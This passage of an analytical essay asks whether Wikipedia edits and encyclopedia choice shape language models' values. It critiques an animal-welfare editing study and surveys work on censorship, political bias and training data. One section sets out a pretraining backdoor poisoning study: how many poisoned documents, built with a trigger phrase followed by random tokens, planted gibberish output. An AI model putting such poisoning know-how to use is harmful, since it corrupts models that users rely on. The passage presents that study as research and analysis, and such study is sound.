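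Wikipedia's gaps can also matter more than similar gaps elsewhere, because some developers repeat its text late in training. Subjects that Wikipedia omits don't get this repetition, even if the web covers them well. To find out which effect is larger in a particular language, developers could train small models with and without that language's Wikipedia edition, then test both on local history, including events the edition omits.

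## Can a small editing campaign change a model?

Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, including many on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. By 2026 they had made 125 edits to 115 articles. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) claim to show that a small group of volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare just by editing Wikipedia. Their experiments support only the much weaker claim that a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text.

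Brazilek and colleagues describe the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules, which would make the campaign advocacy rather than organised manipulation. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, drew objections from some readers. One said that Wikipedia is not supposed to be a propaganda tool, and another warned that its rules forbid recruiting people to influence decisions. Defenders replied that the recruitment rule concerns disputes between editors, and that the volunteers cite reliable sources. The edits do change emphasis, as the volunteers intend.

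### How data attribution works

Data attribution methods estimate which training documents influenced a given model output. Retraining a large model without a document to measure its influence takes far too much compute, so researchers use gradients instead. The gradient for a piece of text has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how much the loss on that text would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so a document's gradient shows which way that document pushes the model.

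Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar, a method that compares the gradient of a training document with the gradient of a query, such as a question and its answer. It rescales both so that a few very large numbers don't dominate, compresses each to about 65,000 numbers, and takes their dot product:

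influence of document d on query q = g(d) · g(q)

Here g(d) and g(q) are the processed gradients, each scaled to length 1. A score near 1 means the document and the query would push the model in almost the same direction, while a score near 0 means the two directions are nearly unrelated. The calculation needs only the finished model and the two texts, so a researcher can score a document that was never in the training data.

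MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, estimates more directly what would have happened without a document. Every training document starts with a weight of 1, and removing it means turning its weight down to 0. MAGIC works backwards through each step of a training run to find how quickly the final loss on a query changes with that weight, then extends the trend in a straight line:

change in loss from removing document i ≈ −∂L/∂wᵢ

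where L is the loss on the query after training and wᵢ is the document's weight. If the result is positive, the model would have predicted the query less well without the document.

This calculation needs the model's saved states from throughout training. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that outsiders have only the final version of models such as Meta's Llama. Researchers can apply MAGIC to those models only for their own fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model.

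MAGIC is also far more accurate. Quirke and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose software Brazilek and colleagues used, fine-tuned a small model 400 times with different documents left out. They then compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.18 for TrackStar. In October 2026, the page for EleutherAI's *Bergson* software included a leaderboard based on another test, in which a model was retrained without the 1% of documents that each method ranked highest. The model's loss rose by 0.100 for MAGIC, 0.045 for a version of TrackStar and 0.062 for BM25, a standard keyword search. Keyword search therefore found influential documents at least as well as TrackStar did.

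### The experiments

Brazilek and colleagues ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. On 31 of the 115 articles, they could pair a section on animal welfare with one of similar length on another subject, such as the company's history or store locations. Some articles had more than one welfare section, so this produced 36 pairs. They also wrote 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 about the same companies and politicians but on other subjects, such as "How many stores does Supermarket D have?" (The paper replaces most names with letters.)

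For each query, the researchers ranked the 72 sections by TrackStar score. The animal-welfare sections took 68% of the top five places for welfare queries and 52% for general ones, against the 50% expected by chance. The comparison was between sections of the same article, so the volunteers' choice of more popular or better-written articles can't explain the result.

Still, the 68% is a share of the top places among 72 chosen sections, and the comparison left out the millions of other documents in Llama's training data. That data ends in December 2023 and the paper doesn't date the edits, so some of them may not have been in it. The queries also made a match easy. Seven of the ten examples in the paper contain the words "animal welfare", so a keyword search would probably have favoured the same sections, but Brazilek and colleagues don't report trying one. Several of the examples are only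 a name and a topic, such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", and the paper lists no answers for any of them. If the queries had no answers attached, the scores reflect how a section would help the model predict the words of the query, which is quite different from influencing what it tells a user.

For the MAGIC experiment, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on 236 documents. Half were text from the campaign (118 of the 125 edits, since seven entries were empty), and half were random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers repeated the process with the documents in five different orders because order can affect the scores.

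In all five, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare queries came from the campaign. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten did. On average, removing one of the campaign's texts would have raised the loss on welfare queries by about 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing a random passage. If the loss is averaged per token, this difference makes each correct token about 0.3% to 0.4% less likely.

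They checked MAGIC's estimates against the actual effect of leaving out five subsets of the documents. The predicted ranking was perfect in all ten runs, five for each set of queries. Their p-value, below 10⁻²³, is much too small for a ranking of five items, because a random guess would get it right once in 120 tries. But ten perfect rankings are strong evidence that MAGIC worked properly here.

The texts that most consistently ranked near the top contained concrete, dated details. One described a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's complaint that the restaurant group was making slow progress. It was in the top ten in four of the five orderings. A text about a politician's record on a ballot measure on confining farm animals and another about a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027 were each in the top ten in three. Scorecard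 ratings and short statements of a politician's position did less well.

In the last experiment, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the campaign's texts and another on the random passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on the campaign's text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.9 | 15.5 |
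| Fine-tuned on the campaign's text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline 32% improvement compares a perplexity of 8.4 with one of 12.4. Comparing with the unmodified model is more natural and gives 29%. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, so fine-tuning on the campaign's text raised that probability from about 8.4% to 11.9%.

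In the abstract, Brazilek and colleagues call the test material "held-out", which normally means the model did not train on it. According to the methods section, however, they trained one model on the 118 campaign texts and the other on the 118 random passages, then measured how well each predicted "both text sets". If those are the same texts they used for training, part of the improvement is memorisation.

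### Topic or attitude?

The table contains the best reason to doubt that the experiments measured values. Fine-tuning on random Wikipedia passages cut perplexity on those passages by 26%, nearly as much as fine-tuning on the campaign's texts cut it on the campaign's subject. The drop for random passages doesn't suggest that the model's values changed, because models get better at predicting whatever they train on. The test can't distinguish this improvement from a change in values.

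The MAGIC result has the same weakness. A random passage about a battleship or a pop album does little to help a model predict a query about hens, so almost any text on animal welfare should score higher. An egg producer's defence of battery cages would contain many of the same words as the campaign's text and might have ranked just as high. The scores measure how much a document helps with a prediction, regardless of the position it supports.

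To learn what the edits did, researchers would need to compare the articles with and without them. Brazilek and colleagues considered using the earlier versions as controls but rejected them because the overlap in subject would have meant "weakening the separation between conditions". That overlap is a reason to use the earlier versions, because if the separation disappears when the subject is held constant, it came from the subject. Their plans for future work do include a comparison with animal-welfare text that the campaign didn't write.

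They also concede that they measured "influence on model prediction quality, not on what a chatbot actually says". They didn't ask any of the models a question and read the answer. Their conclusion that a small campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics" goes well beyond what they measured.

The researchers have a stake in the result. Gnauck is affiliated with Pro-Animal Wikipedians, Brazilek works at a group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy organisations as a cheap way to influence AI. They disclose their ties to the animal-welfare movement, and nothing suggests the numbers are wrong. But the paper leaves out the comparison most likely to shrink the effect, and an outside team might have been less willing to do so.

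One of the clearest criticisms of the perplexity test comes from Brazilek's own later work. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned models on short passages about animals that differed in one feature of style, such as whether they used moral language. Two features at first seemed to have large effects on perplexity. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary, the differences almost vanished. They concluded that the model had been "learning AW [animal welfare] vocabulary, not AW stance". MAGIC also became unstable on these closely matched passages, and they attribute its earlier success to the contrast between whole topics.

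They then built a better test of 50 questions, each with one answer that favours animal welfare and another that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two answers share most of their vocabulary, so a preference for one is more likely to reflect stance rather than wording. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B already preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Its average preference score was 0.774, which means that, on average, it gave tokens in the pro-welfare answers about 2.2 times the probability it gave tokens in the alternatives.

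Fine-tuning on 100 passages of about 140 characters each changed this score. Passages with explicit moral language, such as "cruelty" and "moral duty", raised it to 0.891, while matching passages in neutral, procedural language lowered it to about 0.717. This is some evidence that a small amount of text can affect a model's stance, at least if it is the only text in a fine-tuning run. It also suggests that wording matters as much as subject.

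That is a problem for a Wikipedia campaign, because the neutral point of view policy forbids editors from calling a practice cruel in the encyclopedia's own voice. Text that survives on Wikipedia is closer to the neutral passages, which made Llama slightly less favourable to animals. But the score of Mistral 7B, a larger model from another developer, rose from 0.594 to 0.753 with moral language and to 0.680 with neutral language. Real Wikipedia sections on broken promises about hens may also affect models differently from invented sentences about a trapped animal. Both the direction and the size of the campaign's effect on stance are therefore uncertain.

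*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could settle the question for an open model. It involves taking a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, altering selected documents in the next stretch of data, and repeating that stretch of training. A researcher could do this once with the 115 articles as the campaign left them and once with the earlier versions, then ask both models about restaurants, diets and farming. The difference might be hard to predict, because when Nadkarni and colleagues studied factual knowledge and gender bias this way, the documents that seemed relevant did not fully explain what the models had learned.

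### How much would a frontier model dilute the edits?

Brazilek and colleagues used small models, but they argue that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude. A document's influence should shrink roughly in proportion to the amount of other training text. They reply that developers upweight Wikipedia by a factor of about three and may also train on it for three passes. Assuming that a frontier model trains on 15 trillion tokens and that their 1B model had trained on about 1 trillion, they calculate

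dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

From this they conclude that the real dilution is about two to five times, which would leave most of a large effect in place.

Several of the inputs are doubtful. Developers usually upweight a source by repeating it, so multiplying by three twice may double-count the repetitions. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, didn't upweight Wikipedia in pretraining. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* page, the small model trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Using 9 trillion in the formula instead of 1 trillion gives about 0.2, which would mean the edits count five times as much in a frontier model as in the experiment.

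That implausible answer points to a more basic mistake. The formula compares one pretraining corpus with another, but the MAGIC and perplexity results came from fine-tuning, in which the campaign supplied half or all of the text. The relevant comparison is between its share of the fine-tuning data and its share of a frontier model's training data. If each of the 118 sections is 200 tokens long (an assumption, since the paper doesn't give their length) and the model sees each one nine times, that share is

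(118 × 200 × 9) ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000000014

or about 1.4 tokens in every 100 million. The campaign's texts were roughly half of the MAGIC fine-tuning set, a share about 35 million times as large. Doubling the assumed length of the sections would make little difference to this picture.

The influence isn't necessarily 35 million times weaker, because the effect of a text needn't fall in proportion to its share. On these assumptions, a frontier model would also be trained on each section nine times, while the fine-tuned model was trained on it once. But the calculation shows that the estimate of two to five times can't be derived from the experiments, because they didn't measure the effect of these edits during pretraining.

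Controlled experiments suggest that a larger training corpus dilutes the effect of a given text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens after inserting chosen texts, including Wikipedia passages, between 1 and 256 times. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the same text less well. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. An edit should therefore have more effect if the developer repeats Wikipedia near the end of training, as some do.

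Brazilek and colleagues' other answer to the problem of dilution is that the promises and criticisms in the edits also appear in news reports, trade magazines, company press releases and campaigners' reports. They argue that a frontier model trained on all of these should learn to connect a supermarket with its broken promise on eggs, and Wikipedia would then be an "authoritative anchor" for a larger group of documents. They add that larger models memorise more of their training data, which is well established.

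This makes frontier models more likely to know about the broken promise, but less likely to know about it because of the edit. If 300 other pages describe the promise, a model trained without the Wikipedia section would probably still learn about it. The section matters most when little else has been written on the subject, but then the model may not learn the claim, because little other text repeats it and the section is a tiny share of the training data.

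The edits might have more influence than this suggests if other websites copy them or journalists find the story through Wikipedia. They can also affect a chatbot's answers without training if the chatbot looks up the article, which may be the more practical benefit for the campaign. The study didn't test either possibility.

### What 250 documents can do

One experiment seems to support the idea that a few documents are enough to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

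The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The largest model didn't need more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

This result undermines any argument based only on percentages, including one that uses only the 1.4 in 100 million figure. The animal-welfare campaign isn't far from this attack in absolute size. The attack's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the campaign's 118 sections would supply about 212,000 if a model were trained on each of them nine times.

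But a backdoor is unusually easy to teach. All 250 documents teach the same rule, and no clean text contradicts it because the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data. A model can learn that gibberish follows one strange phrase without changing how it writes about anything else.

A general attitude to farm animals has no such protection. A frontier model trains on enormous numbers of recipes, farming manuals, restaurant reviews, novels and news reports, all of which affect how it writes about animals. Clean text may do little to weaken a backdoor, but much of this text would work against the campaign's edits. The edits also teach the model many separate lessons, on subjects such as a restaurant's eggs, a development bank's loans and a senator's votes.

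This difference may also help explain why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, while Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus weakened memorisation. Wei and colleagues tested models' recall of many separate texts, some of which appeared only once, whereas Souly and colleagues tested one rule that hundreds of documents repeated.

In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, which can also weaken a planted preference. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents.

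In the animal-welfare campaign, the closest thing to a trigger is an obscure name. If a national committee on animal welfare appears in very few documents, a new section in its Wikipedia article could plausibly change what a model associates with it. A few such sections are much less likely to change how the model answers when asked whether it is wrong to eat chicken.

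## Do models trained on different encyclopedias take on different values?

The animal-welfare campaign changed 115 articles in an encyclopedia with millions of articles. Any influence of the text should be much easier to detect if researchers swap the whole encyclopedia and keep everything else the same. Yang and Roberts (2021) did this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* with Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia, which cover the same country under very different rules.

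### Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia

Yang and Roberts report that Baidu, which reviews changes to Baidu Baike in advance, required editors to register under their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders or the military, editors could cite only government outlets such as Xinhua and *People's Daily*. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", a Chinese name for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng, though the Chinese Wikipedia covered both. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page called "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message.

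China has blocked the Chinese Wikipedia continuously since May 2015. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia, so it attracted developers who needed a lot of Chinese text.

Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case), which one can picture as an arrow. A program called Word2Vec adjusts the arrows until words used in similar contexts point in similar directions, so "purse" ends up close to "handbag" and far from "airplane". Another team had already run Word2Vec on both encyclopedias.

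The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yang and Roberts used it to score each political word:

score = average cosine with favourable words − average cosine with unfavourable words

In a hypothetical example, "democracy" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "stability" and 0.10 with "chaos" in one set of embeddings, so its score is 0.20. In the other set, the similarities are 0.15 and 0.25, so the score is −0.10 and "democracy" is closer to "chaos".

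Yang and Roberts repeated this for groups of related words, using two lists for comparison. One list followed Communist Party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The other was a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words. The table shows the difference between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike's embeddings were less favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

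| Subject | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General positive against negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protests and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of this is what one would expect from censorship, but the two word lists sometimes disagree. Baidu Baike's embeddings linked freedom and protest with disorder, but not with negative words in general. For dissidents, the general list gave the opposite of the expected result. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for their names to acquire clear associations. Of the 18 dissidents and activists, 12 had more pages linking to them on the Chinese Wikipedia than on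 Baidu Baike, although the Chinese Wikipedia was a fraction of the size. Censorship may have left the embeddings with few associations for the dissidents, rather than hostile ones.

Yang and Roberts then labelled 5,000 ordinary Chinese headlines by sentiment and trained three kinds of classifier on them, once with each set of embeddings. They tested the classifiers on about 12,600 headlines that contained the political words.

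Accuracy was nearly the same, but the mistakes differed. The best classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the classifiers rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human label and the Wikipedia version's label were positive, but the Baidu Baike version labeled it negative.

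These effects were modest. The gap on headlines about freedom was 0.13 with the simplest classifier but only 0.04 with the most accurate one. The largest difference in the embeddings was for the Communist Party, but ratings of headlines about it showed little clear difference. A strong association in the embeddings therefore didn't reliably change the output.

The two versions used the same program and the same labels, so the choice of encyclopedia must have caused the differences. Yang and Roberts concede that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of other differences between the encyclopedias, including who chooses to edit them and what those people know.

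The result also doesn't carry over directly to modern models. Word2Vec represents a word the same way in every sentence, and it was trained only on the encyclopedia. A modern model takes the whole sentence into account and can train on both encyclopedias along with much other text. A successor study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a large web collection closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the number from Baidu's sites, so the Chinese Wikipedia's share was about 0.04% and Baidu Baike's was at most 0.1%. The study's training experiment used state news instead of encyclopedias.

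Comparing finished chatbots from China and the United States wouldn't settle the question either. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese chatbot might avoid a subject regardless of what its training text contained.

### Political tone in the English Wikipedia

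In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) looked for a slant in the English Wikipedia and then for the same slant in a commercial model. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the paper. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names, and found paragraphs that mentioned them in an October 2022 copy of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated the tone towards each term as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), using up to about 200 paragraphs per term.

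The average tone was more negative for right-leaning figures among American presidents, senators, members of the House, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists. Rozado found the same for news organisations and the prime ministers of Western countries, and describes the overall tendency as mild to moderate. But Rozado found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks. If Wikipedia's editors were simply hostile to the right, the articles that mention Conservative MPs should have been more negative too. Rozado suggests that British politics may be less polarised, and that people who share a name with an MP may have blurred the result.

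To compare Wikipedia with an AI model, Rozado ran Word2Vec on the whole of Wikipedia and measured how closely each political term was associated with positive and negative words. He made the same measurements in an OpenAI embedding model and found a mild-to-moderate correlation between the two sets of results. In City Journal, a Manhattan Institute magazine, he called this "preliminary evidence" and described the similarity as "slight".

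The correlation doesn't show that Wikipedia was the cause. Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on newspapers, and OpenAI presumably trained on many of the same ones. If the press writes more harshly about one senator than another, both sets of embeddings could reflect that even if OpenAI had never used Wikipedia. Rozado rules out influence in the other direction, because the Wikipedia text is from 2022, but accepts that a hidden variable could have affected both. Researchers could check by training embeddings on newspapers alone and seeing whether they match OpenAI's as well as the Wikipedia embeddings do. The OpenAI model is also separate from ChatGPT. It turns text into numbers for uses such as search, and its associations may differ from ChatGPT's.

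It is disputed whether Wikipedia is at fault for the unequal tone. In a review of the report for The Signpost, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, Bayer (2024) notes that Rozado apparently didn't check the automatic ratings against human ones. Rozado did confirm that terms such as "Nelson Mandela" and "Joseph Goebbels" were rated as expected, but those are easy cases. Bayer reproduces the ratings for the Yankee Institute, a conservative think tank. GPT-3.5 rated one mention negative because the passage said a trade union had clashed with the institute, and another positive when the passage did little more than name the institute's president.

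These examples suggest that the ratings partly reflect events. An accurate paragraph about a governor's fraud conviction will sound negative however carefully an editor words it. If one party's politicians had been involved in more scandals or bitter conflicts during these years, a fair encyclopedia would describe them more negatively on average. Bayer mentions a related possibility, that Republicans in Congress have moved further from the centre than Democrats, but calls it speculative. Rozado doesn't test either explanation. He does consider whether conservatives themselves express more negative emotion, but gives reasons to doubt it.

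Another reply is that the tone comes from the sources, which Wikipedia's neutrality rule tells editors to follow. This only partly absolves the editors, because they also choose the sources. The Signpost's *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (2023) describes a study based on a dataset of 30 million citations. The study found a liberal tilt in the news outlets Wikipedia cites, even after controlling for the outlets' factual reliability. The origin of the tone matters for language models because a model trained on the newspapers themselves could pick it up without Wikipedia.

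### Training with and without Wikipedia

A few studies have trained language models on different sources and compared them. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model from scratch separately on Indonesian text from Wikipedia, a news site and a web crawl. They then tested each version on 544 pairs of sentences that differed in one word or phrase. In one pair, Sundanese people, Indonesia's second-largest ethnic group, are known as friendly in one sentence and stiff in the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence was more predictable to the model, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

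The models preferred the stereotype in about 318 of the 544 pairs for the web crawl (a score of 0.585), 302 for Wikipedia (0.555) and 297 for news (0.546). Hanif and colleagues attribute the web crawl's higher score to its lack of human review. That is plausible, but the web crawl and Wikipedia differ by only 16 pairs, and random guessing would typically vary by about 12. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model on each source. The gap between Wikipedia and news is too small to mean much.

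Mixing the Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedias into the Indonesian one raised the bias score in every language tested. The increase may come from greater language ability rather than more stereotypes in those editions. A model that hasn't learned Javanese will score about 0.5 on Javanese pairs, which is chance, and can't prefer the stereotype until it has learned some of the language. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that more capable models generally had higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine small ones. A source can therefore seem less biased only because the model learned less from it.

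Removing a source from a training mixture is a more realistic way to test its influence. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one kind of text at a time. Books and varied web pages improved the models' performance most, but also contributed most to toxic output. The toxicity result isn't evidence about political values, because the measure counts insults, profanity and threats, and a model can express extreme views without using any of these.

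An experiment like this also needs a control for the amount of text, such as the one Trhlik and colleagues used. They copied every sentence that contained a gendered word, swapped the genders in the copies and added them to the training text, which reduced the model's bias. When they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated instead, its bias fell only a little. The equivalent test for an encyclopedia would compare removing Wikipedia with removing the same amount of ordinary text. Many university groups could run this test, since each of Trhlik and colleagues' training runs took just over 30 hours of processor time.

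Researchers have shown that training on partisan text can change a language model's political answers. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes training two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on left-leaning or right-leaning text. Their answers to a political questionnaire generally moved toward the text's political leaning. On social questions, RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on social media and 0.64 after training on news. An encyclopedia whose editors try to keep their opinions out of it might have less effect than either.

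### Different languages, different encyclopedias

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compared 150 concepts across Wikipedia's language editions and reports that the framing converges in science and diverges in religion. Bayer summarises a study of Wikipedia's articles on Balhae, an ancient kingdom whose history South Korea and China dispute. The English article calls it multi-ethnic and acknowledges the dispute, while the Chinese and Korean articles emphasise the dominance of a single people.

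Models can also give conflicting answers in different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) asked models who owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. For a territory claimed by China, the Philippines and Vietnam, a model might name a different owner in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Newspapers, schoolbooks and government websites in each language also tend to support the national claim, so the conflicting answers do not necessarily come from differences between the Wikipedias.

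Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, gave models Wikipedia passages to consult on the same territories. They measured how much the language of the question affected which claimant a model favoured. For Cohere's Command-R, this measure fell from 28.7 without passages to 12.2 with passages in the language of the question, and to 5.9 with passages in several languages. Even a single edition made this model less partisan, which suggests that Wikipedia was more even-handed than what the model had learned in training. But GPT-4o's answers agreed across languages slightly less often with passages only in the language of the question (77.2%) than without passages (79.9%). These results come from giving models articles to consult, so they can't show what training on one edition would do.

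The evidence on Taiwan is also indirect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty when asked in Chinese than in English, because they more often adopted Beijing's framing. The possible causes it lists include state media, moderated social networks and the Chinese Wikipedia, where editors fight over political subjects, but it didn't test any of them separately. Chinese officials would also reject the scoring, which treats a "one China" answer as a failure.

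### Biased compared with what?

Like the Taiwan benchmark, all of these measurements need a zero point that somebody has to choose. Rozado chose equal average tone towards left and right. Bayer objects that Wikipedia's neutrality rule doesn't require this, and gives the example of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Wikipedia's list of winners is 97% male because 97% of the winners are men. Bayer also points out that eight of Rozado's ten groups of people and organisations are American, although people all over the world write and read the English Wikipedia. An article that seems left-leaning to readers in Texas may be centrist by Danish standards.

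Using another encyclopedia as the neutral baseline also has problems. Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes, has been an obvious candidate since October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were further to the right, while its biographies of Democrats showed no shift. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral. Someone who thinks Wikipedia is unfair to Republicans could call the difference a correction.

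Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The models also rated Wikipedia as favouring socially liberal politicians, so its better score doesn't mean it has no slant. But the models were probably all trained on Wikipedia and may have learned from it what neutral writing sounds like.

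Yang and Roberts faced the same difficulty. They used the Chinese Wikipedia as the best available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but it isn't a neutral standard, and its embeddings produced errors too. One headline in their test was about whether the spread of "cancel culture" was the fault of freedom. The classifier matched the negative human label when it used Baidu Baike's embeddings, but not when it used Wikipedia's. In their conclusion, they ask what "unbiased" would look like for attitudes to democracy or surveillance, and their only answer is a body of text from which no idea is excluded in advance. This seems right as a minimum, but it leaves open how much space each idea should get.

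A developer deciding whether to include Wikipedia only needs to compare it with the other text available. By that standard, the Indonesian experiment slightly favours Wikipedia over a web crawl, at least on stereotypes.

Researchers can test whether an encyclopedia's slant reaches a model without a neutral standard if they have two versions of the same encyclopedia. The Russian Wikipedia and Ruwiki, a site that copied its articles and changed some to conform to Russian law, are such a pair. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with those on Ruwiki, but they studied only the texts. Because the two sites share so much wording, Ruwiki is a much closer match for the Russian Wikipedia than Baidu Baike is for the Chinese Wikipedia. If someone trained one model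 on Ruwiki and another on the Russian Wikipedia, then asked both about the subjects Ruwiki's editors had changed, any consistent difference in the answers would come from those changes.

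## Does the slant survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot?

A model trained on Ruwiki might absorb its slant without showing it to users, because most people use only the post-trained assistant. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Bladon and Bent found most of the national bias in the chat versions, not the base models, but most of the deep bias in Olmo-3-7B was in place before post-training began. Three more studies, each using a different method, trace political or commercial preferences from training text to model.

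### Political text at each stage

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured the political lean of six datasets used to train three open models. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

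| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
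| Preference judgements | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text was much more one-sided. The true imbalance may be larger in all six datasets. When Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling method on news articles that people had already labelled, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

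To find out whether models take the same positions as their training text, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries. One statement was about free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in 72 forms, some of which reversed its meaning, and sampled 30 answers to each form. A model's stance on a policy is its average answer, on a scale from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour). For a dataset, the stance is

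stance of the data = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it.

Across eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their data. The estimates are rough because they rest on only eight policies. Falcon 2's correlation was also 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

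A bigger problem is that the stances in the four datasets from before post-training correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

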